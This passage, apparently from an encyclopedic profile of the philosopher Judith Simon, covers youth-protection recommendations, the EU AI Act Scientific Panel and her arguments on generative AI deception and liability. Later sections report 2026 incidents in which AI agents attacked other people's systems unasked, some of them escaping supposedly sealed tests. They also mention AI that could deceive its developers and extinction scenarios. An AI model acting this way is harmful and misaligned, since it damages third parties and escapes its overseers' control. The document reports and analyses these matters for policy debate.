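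Lueks and colleagues also worry about what governments might do with age checks once everyone has to pass them. Some Wikipedia articles contain material that somebody could call unsuitable for children, so a broad rule might force every reader of the site to prove their age. The preferred methods also have a political drawback, because they give more power to Apple and Google, whose software runs most phones.

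### What the three bodies recommended

The German Ethics Council published *Protection, Participation and Empowerment of Children and Adolescents in the Digital World* on 11 June 2026. The Council took its three-tier model of age checks from the preprint. Simon, one of the preprint's four authors, co-chaired the work, and the other three commented on the draft. The two documents therefore do not independently support each other.

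Frister summed up the Council's view of a legal minimum age for social media as "no", according to a press release from the German Ethics Council (2026). The opinion gives four reasons:

- The risks come from particular features, such as endless feeds, which a platform could switch off for young users.
- Children of the same age differ greatly in maturity.
- A limit on social media ignores other services, and children might move to chatbots instead.
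- It would keep children from taking part in digital life and learning to handle it, and would override parents' judgment.

The Council wanted stricter duties for platforms instead. They should remove features that encourage excessive use, for adults as well as children. Services open to children should not use profiling, tracking or algorithmic feeds, and their default settings should restrict contact to people the child has approved.

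The Council found a gap in the law on chatbots. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, covers services that make users' content public, so it does not cover most generative AI. The AI Act has no explicit rules for protecting minors. The Council asked for European rules on generative AI modelled on the Digital Services Act, and for changes to the German states' treaty on youth protection in the media. It did not propose a minimum age for chatbots.

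Simon presented the recommendations to the press. In her published remarks, she said that a blanket ban goes too far because it cuts children off from participation and learning, and not far enough because it ignores chatbots (Frister and Simon 2026, *Statements anlässlich der Veröffentlichung der Ad-hoc-Stellungnahme*). She compared it to driving a lawnmower over a vegetable bed when one could dig out the dandelions. She blamed the state of the digital world mainly on companies that put profit before children, and named emotional dependence as a particular danger of chatbots.

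The family ministry's Commission of Independent Experts followed on 24 June with 56 recommendations. Its *Strengthening Development, Taking Responsibility* (2026) offers two options on age. The first would bar children under 13 from having social media accounts and apply graded protections up to 18. The second would set no general age limit but would restrict particular services and functions, such as live streams or open contact features, according to their risk. The commission rejected a uniform limit of 15 or 16 and, like the Council, wanted Europe to act together.

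The duties that the Commission of Independent Experts proposed for platforms resemble the Council's, but its ban on addictive design applies only to minors' accounts. The experts went further on AI companions, chatbots designed to create emotional closeness. They want a legal minimum age of 13 for these, preferably across the EU, with reliable age checks, protection against emotional dependence and a clear warning that the relationship is not with a human being. Where research is still limited, as with new uses of AI, they relied on the precautionary principle.

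The EU's Special Panel handed its report to von der Leyen on 13 July. Bitkom (2026) welcomed the panel's proposal, which it describes as giving children under 13 risk-based, accompanied access. The German commission's first option would instead bar them from having accounts.

Simon belonged to one body that rejected a general minimum age and another that offered it as an option. Her remarks on 11 June suggest that she preferred the second option, which is close to the Council's position. The limit for AI companions can also be reconciled with the Council's reasoning. The Council objected to general age limits because the danger lies in particular features, and in an AI companion the dangerous feature, the emotional bond, is the purpose of the product.

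### For and against an age limit

The case for a limit starts with how many children have problems. According to figures cited by the Ethics Council, 21.5% of 10- to 17-year-olds in Germany reported risky use of social media in autumn 2025, and another 6.6% reported pathological use. Those with pathological use more often reported depression, anxiety, poor sleep and suicidal thoughts. This correlation doesn't prove that social media causes these problems, since unhappy children may spend more time online, but children remain exposed if a government waits for certainty.

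A limit would also help parents who cannot persuade their children to stay off a platform. The Council admits that even committed parents have limited influence once their children's friends are online. If only one family keeps its 12-year-old off, the child may become isolated, whereas a common rule would keep most of the child's friends off too. The Council understands why some parents would welcome this, but holds that their relief does not justify taking the decision away from other parents.

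Some of the Council's objections are stronger than others. Children differ in maturity at every age, yet the law still sets a minimum age for buying alcohol. The point about chatbots could support a wider limit just as well as no limit. The objection about features is better, since it would be odd to ban a service when its makers could remove what makes it harmful. But this objection depends on regulators forcing them to do so, and the Council itself finds that enforcement of the Digital Services Act has been inadequate.

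The practical difficulty is harder to answer. Enforcing a limit of 13 requires telling 12-year-olds from 13-year-olds, but many children that age have no identity document, and face scans are often wrong by years. Parents can enter the right age on a child's phone, but then the limit depends on the parents again. Germany also faces a legal obstacle, because the Digital Services Act probably prevents member states from imposing stricter duties of their own on platforms.

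Prien nevertheless called a limit of 13 for independent use of social media the right way forward in principle, as WDEZ reported.

### The AI Act Scientific Panel

On 1 June 2026, ten days before the Ethics Council's opinion, the European Commission appointed the AI Act Scientific Panel. Simon was one of 60 members chosen from more than 1,000 applicants, according to the University of Hamburg (2026). Members serve in a personal capacity for renewable two-year terms. No country may have more than three members, and Germany has three: Simon, Mario Fritz and Marius Hobbhahn. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair.

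The panel advises national authorities and the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models. These models can perform many different tasks, and other companies build them into their products. The panel helps decide how to classify and test them, and it can alert the AI Office to systemic risks, meaning dangers from the most capable models that could spread across the EU. The AI Office then decides how to respond.

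Most of the expertise the European Commission lists for the panel is technical, such as testing what models can do, cybersecurity and measuring computing power. The Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) also mentions societal impact, which is closer to Simon's work. Panel members sign a declaration of confidentiality, so outsiders may learn little about what any one of them contributes, whereas the Ethics Council publishes its opinions and presents them to the press.

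On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting on incidents in which people had lost control of AI models. It also discussed technical developments in monitorability (how well people can follow what a model is doing) and recursive self-improvement (AI systems helping to build better AI systems). The European Commission's notice of the meeting lists these subjects but does not attribute views to Simon or any other member.

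### Appointments in autumn 2026

Alexander Dobrindt, the federal interior minister, appointed Simon to the scientific advisory board of the Federal Agency for Civic Education for four years from 1 September 2026. In October her research group announced that the Academy of Sciences in Hamburg had elected her as one of six new full members.

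## Public positions on generative AI and the dangers of advanced models

In 2020 the medical magazine *ärztliches journal* asked Simon who is responsible when an AI system makes a wrong decision (*KI, das unbekannte Wesen*). She repeated her view that software cannot take responsibility. In her view, responsibility can move between the people or organisations behind a system, for instance from a program's maker to its user, but never from people to technology.

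Simon gave the example of a company that buys an AI program and trains it further on its own data. If the program then causes harm, someone must determine whether the fault was already in the product or came from how the buyer used it. A company that develops and uses its own AI has nobody else to blame. The interviewer worried that with so many people involved, nobody would be liable. Simon accepted that this was a legal problem but said it was not completely new, since courts already decide how much each party contributed to a harm. Her 2015 account of responsibility had no rule for dividing responsibility, and this answer fills that gap only partly, by leaving the division to judges. They may find it difficult because, as Simon pointed out, even programmers cannot follow how a deep-learning system reaches its results.

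### Old data and immature products

In late 2023, a year after ChatGPT's release, the foreign-policy magazine *Internationale Politik* asked Simon about the risks and opportunities of AI. In the resulting piece, *„KI ist ein sehr konservatives Instrument“* (2023), she said that the greatest danger was that AI carries the past into the future. For example, if a bank has rarely lent money to people from a poor district, its records will contain few borrowers from there who repaid a loan, and a program that learns from those records may go on turning such people away. Simon called AI "conservative" because it preserves past patterns unless developers actively correct for them. People whom society already disadvantages are at the greatest risk.

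Simon was most annoyed with the industry for releasing immature technology for commercial reasons and leaving others to deal with the consequences. The launch of ChatGPT surprised her and many of her colleagues in computer science, and she compared it to a false start in a race. She attributed the upheaval less to a technical breakthrough than to free access, a business decision by a company that knew about problems such as bias.

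Simon was torn about the open letter of 22 March 2023 that asked AI developers to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. Her first impulse was that a pause would be good, whether or not it was realistic. She knew some of the early signatories from joint research, and she thought many people shared the letter's concerns about privacy, bias and discrimination. But she distrusted other signatories, such as Elon Musk, who had an AI project of his own, and she did not believe the scenario in which AI takes over the world.

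Simon had no sympathy for a second appeal, from the end of May, signed by Sam Altman, the head of ChatGPT's developer OpenAI. She said Altman was treating AI as a force of nature when it was his own company's product. Both she and the interviewers wrongly described the May appeal as another call for a pause. It was a single sentence stating that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and it did not ask anyone to stop anything, so Altman's company was not ignoring a halt he had called for. Simon's complaint about responsibility still holds, because the sentence did not commit its signatories to anything.

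Simon said that governments regulate the people who develop and use AI, not AI itself. She thought this could work very well if the penalties were high enough to hurt. She wanted Europe to act together because a single country matters too little to large companies, and she ultimately hoped for a global agreement.

### Four kinds of deception

In 2024 Simon, the legal scholar Spiecker gen. Döhmann and the computer scientist von Luxburg wrote *Generative KI*, a discussion paper for the Leopoldina, Germany's national academy of sciences. They wrote in their own names and promised to go "beyond euphoria and simple solutions". Simon made her most developed argument about generative AI a year later in *Generative AI, Quadruple Deception & Trust*, a paper in the journal Social Epistemology. In August 2025 she summarised it in *Generative AI and Four Types of Deception* for the American Philosophical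 Association's blog.

Generative AI produces text, images or sound by predicting what is probable from patterns in its training data. Simon argues that the results can therefore look convincing without any grounding in truth. She distinguishes four ways this can deceive people.

| What people get wrong | Example | Who misleads whom |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whom they are dealing with | A client takes a chatbot for a human psychotherapist | The company running the chatbot misleads its clients |
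| What AI is capable of | A user believes that a chatbot feels empathy | People who promote AI as understanding or conscious mislead users, who also see human traits in machines unprompted |
| Whether content is genuine | A fake video of a politician; a scientific paper with invented references | Whoever makes or spreads the content misleads the public |
| What the software is doing | A user thinks a chatbot has found a text that it has just written | Companies that present chatbots as search engines mislead users |

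The paper builds on Simon's earlier distinction between trust and trustworthiness. Deception interferes with the signs people use to judge who or what deserves their trust.

A client who mistakes a chatbot for a human therapist may trust it too much. Learning the truth could reduce that trust to a sensible level, but it could also make the client distrust the clinic or everyone they meet online. Simon notes that this kind of deception has been central to AI since its early days. A machine passes Alan Turing's test if people cannot tell it from a human.

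Telling users that they are talking to a machine does not stop them from overrating it. In the 1960s people attributed empathy to ELIZA, a simple chatbot, even when they knew it was a program. Their reaction turned its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, into a fierce critic of AI. Simon uses therapy to show why this matters. Clients expect a therapist to say suitable things and to have a certain attitude towards them, but a chatbot can only imitate the words. She allows that a strict behaviourist, who thinks therapy works without any relationship, could accept a chatbot as a full substitute. She also attributes some suicides to users' belief that a chatbot was their friend or therapist.

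Simon considers it obvious that current AI has no empathy or consciousness, and cites Searle's Chinese Room argument in support, as the Ethics Council did in 2023. Functionalists would object here too, because on their view some users who credit AI with understanding might be right. But the worry about therapy does not depend on who is right, because a client cannot tell from fluent answers whether the AI cares.

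Fake videos and invented studies lead people to believe false things. They also damage trust in honest sources, since someone who has seen enough fakes may dismiss a genuine recording. In 2025 Simon called this a major threat to democracy, citing among other evidence the World Economic Forum's 2024 risk report, which ranked AI-generated misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years. That ranking measures experts' fears, not how many people fakes have persuaded. Simon was less sure of the threat in 2023, when she told IP that people are mostly influenced in the direction they already lean, though fakes might strengthen that tendency.

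The confusion between searching and writing is the most original item on the list. A search engine finds texts that already exist, while a language model produces new ones. Simon imagines searching her mailbox with a tool that includes generative AI. If she cannot be sure that the email it "finds" existed before she searched, she can no longer rely on the tool or, eventually, her own memory.

Simon also says that when generative AI answers correctly, it does so by luck. Pritchard similarly argues in *Generative AI is untrustworthy* that such AI is an "unsafe" source and that trusting it does not lead to knowledge. In epistemology, a belief is safe if it could not easily have been false. But a process can use probabilities and still almost never go wrong, so whether an answer is lucky depends on how often the system errs on questions of that kind. Many chatbots now search the web and link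 to the pages they used. This narrows the gap between finding information and generating text, although a model can still misreport a page it has actually found.

### Deception without intent

Simon does not require an intention to mislead in her definition of deception, though many philosophers do. Under their definition, a fake video made to swing an election is deception, but a user who sees empathy in a chatbot may just be mistaken. Simon drops the requirement because deception does the same damage whether or not anyone meant it, because outsiders often cannot discover what a developer intended, and because a definition without intent makes it easier to hold developers responsible.

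She compares this with two legal approaches to discrimination. An employer that requires office workers to be at least 1.80 metres tall excludes most women, even if nobody meant to exclude them. Under disparate treatment, a rejected applicant has to show that the employer intended to discriminate, which is notoriously difficult. Under disparate impact, the unequal effect can be enough.

The points about harm and proof do not fully justify Simon's definition of deception. A driver who kills someone by accident does the same harm as one who does it on purpose, and the motive may be just as hard to establish, but only the second is a murderer. The third reason concerns what people want to achieve by using the word "deception". Simon openly calls her definition a conceptual choice, based on the premise that more power brings more responsibility, and she accepts that it blurs the line between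 being deceived and making a mistake.

The comparison with discrimination suggests how to redraw that line. In US law, an employer can defend a requirement that has an unequal effect if the job really needs it. A similar test for AI would be whether the developer could have foreseen and avoided the false belief. If a company gives its chatbot a human name and a photograph and never says that it is a machine, customers will predictably take it for a person, even if the designers only wanted it to seem friendly. If a customer overlooks a large label saying that it is a machine, the customer has made a mistake. "Negligence" would be a more precise word than "deception" for what the company did in the first case. Simon also demands that companies answer for harm from "ill intent or negligence", and someone who rejects her definition of deception can still accept that demand.

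Other scholars have also broadened the notion of deception. Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Banal Deception Human-AI Ecosystems*, treat false or misleading chatbot answers as "banal" deception. Tarsney, in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, argues for stricter standards against deception for AI-generated content than people ordinarily apply to one another. Tarsney also considers the danger that future AI systems might deceive people for ends of their own, which does not fit neatly into any of Simon's four kinds of deception. Simon's list covers misunderstandings about AI and misuse of it. It has no separate category for a system that misleads its own developers about what it is doing, although a definition of deception that does not require intent could easily include such a system.

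According to the abstract in Universität Hamburg's *Newly published* (2025), Simon's paper ends by setting out duties for those who design, develop and deploy generative AI, and for its public discussion and governance. Schneier on Security's *AI and Liability* (2026) reports that a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that users can check the answers for themselves. The ruling is close to Simon's view that a company should be held responsible for misleading people even if it did not intend to.

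### Learning to think without a chatbot

In a 2025 *Denken bleibt Pflicht* interview with Sommer about universities, Simon described the launch of ChatGPT as an experiment on society. She called it "doubly negligent" to release an unfinished system and then stir up fears about AI.

Simon's main worry about students was that they would never become skilled enough to check ChatGPT's work. People usually acquire expertise through tedious repetition. A programmer can leave the coding to ChatGPT and just look for errors, but only after writing enough code to recognise errors quickly. Students have the same incentive as everyone else to skip this practice. Simon did not say how much practice is enough, and the answer probably differs between subjects.

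Simon accepted that students use generative AI and that employers expect efficiency, but denied that teachers must therefore use it in class. She saw her job as helping students develop their personalities and think critically, which might mean explaining the limits of AI or reading Leibniz or Marx with them. She adapts her exams to what she wants students to learn. When reading matters most, she gives oral exams and lets students bring handwritten notes. When writing matters most, students could write in class and comment on each other's drafts.

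Simon did see one benefit of generative AI, which is that it forces universities to ask what education is for and which skills people should still learn once a machine can imitate them.

In the interview, she also updated her earlier remarks on bias. In 2020 she had said that AI systems could usually do only one thing well. Language models can be used almost anywhere, which she said makes bias harder to correct, because corrections usually have to fit a particular use.

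### A pause, negligence and liability

On 6 June 2026 the radio station WDR 5 interviewed Simon about whether the world needs a pause in AI development and what it would achieve. According to the University of Hamburg, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, had called for a pause because people were losing control.

The subject became more urgent over the summer, when the public learned of incidents involving AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, for example by browsing websites and running programs. Cornelißen (2026), in *Freilaufende KI-Agenten*, counted at least ten cases made public since July in which agents from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google had attacked other people's systems without anyone asking them to. As far as Cornelißen knew, nobody had paid for the damage. Dornig (2026), in *Amerikanische KI-Chefs plädieren für gebremste Entwicklung*, reported that large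 American AI companies said in mid-September they were prepared to slow development.

Two days later Simon replied that slowing down was not enough and that developers first had to make AI safer. In Deutschlandfunk's *KI* (2026), she accused developers of negligence for connecting such powerful systems to the internet. She also said that rules could not control the systems. This is compatible with her 2023 view that regulation could work very well, because a heavy fine can deter a company from connecting an unsafe system to the internet even if no rule can control the system once it is connected.

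Simon's objection is reasonable because a slower pace alone might only delay the same unsafe product, although safety research also needs the time that a slowdown would provide. Keeping systems off the internet is difficult because an agent that cannot go online is useless for many of the tasks people want it for, and some of the incidents Cornelißen lists began in tests that were supposed to be sealed off. The charge of negligence is strongest where developers had reason to doubt that the tests were sealed off and went ahead anyway.

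On 23 September the newspaper FAZ published an interview with Simon on how to prevent AI models from attacking companies and individuals. The headline quoted her demand that companies be liable for what they delegate to AI agents. In *Wer haftet für KI-Agenten?* (Hauser, 2026), lawyers likewise explained that an agent is not a legal person. As in Simon's 2020 example, a developer that runs its own agent cannot pass the blame to a customer. If a travel agency uses another company's agent to book flights and the agent breaks into an airline's computers, a court still has to decide how much each of them contributed.

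In November, Simon proposed prison sentences for chief executives of AI companies, according to *Schäden durch KI-Agenten* (2026). She argued that hackers can face years in prison for breaking into computer systems, while people merely shrug when an AI agent does the same. Heute's *Haftstrafe für KI-Bosse?* (2026) named OpenAI as an example of such a company.

The comparison with hackers has a weakness, since a hacker breaks in on purpose. German criminal law punishes carelessness only where a statute says so, and its main offence of unauthorised access to data requires intent. Simon's proposal would therefore probably need a new offence, at least in Germany. As with deception, she wants to hold powerful people responsible without proving what they intended. But a prison sentence needs a firmer basis than an award of damages. A law could require proof that a chief executive knew of a serious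 danger and ignored it, which would exclude unforeseeable accidents.

### Extinction and present harms

When the newspaper taz asked Simon on 12 October whether AI was as great a danger as the climate crisis or war, she replied that she found this hard to quantify (Bergt, 2026, *Wie gefährlich ist KI wirklich?*). She said AI was clearly a danger, but not in the way people usually present it. She observed that the public debate was mainly about frontier models, the most capable systems of the day. The headline quotes her as saying that what people want is not what is good for them. Ten days later she was on Deutschlandfunk again, discussing people's tendency to treat AI as human, which is also part of her work on deception, and whether they should be nice to chatbots.

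Other critics are most concerned about human extinction. A researcher interviewed in acTVism's *Forscher warnt „Uebermenschliche KI wuerde uns alle toeten“* (2025) argued that developers grow AI systems rather than design them, and have little ability to steer them. The researcher predicted that as the systems become more capable, they will develop goals that people do not share, and that a sufficiently intelligent one would kill everyone as a side effect, without malice.

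Simon rejected the idea of an AI takeover in 2023 and said she was less worried about AI developing on its own than about the people selling it. The incidents of 2026 make that contrast harder to defend, because agents did harmful things that nobody had told them to do. Someone who fears extinction would see these incidents as an early, mild form of the problem. Simon can answer that people built the agents and connected them to the internet. Many people who fear extinction would also support her demand to make AI safer before going on. Alena Buyx, the former chair of the Ethics Council, gave a similar warning on the day of Simon's September interview. According to *Buyx warnt vor unkontrollierbaren KI-Risiken* (2026), she was worried about the global AI race and said that scientists had been warning of uncontrollable risks for years.

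The other side thinks that the industry's warnings distract from what it is already doing. Rudl (2026), in *Verantwortungslose KI-Panik*, complains that AI companies have warned for years about technology they released themselves, and that little has improved, partly because they set the terms of the debate. Simon made much the same complaint about Altman in 2023. She also shares this side's concern for people AI already harms, such as those whom biased software treats unfairly. But a company may have selfish reasons for giving a true warning, and by September 2026 Simon herself was treating powerful models as a serious danger.

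Her focus on responsibility lets her partly agree with both sides, since someone should answer for a biased credit decision as well as for a break-in by an AI agent. This approach works best for harm that a court can assess afterwards. A company that expects to pay for a break-in has a reason to prevent it, but no company could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions of people, and after an extinction nobody would be left to sue. Liability comes too late for dangers on that scale, so protection against them depends mostly on developers making AI safer first, as Simon demands.
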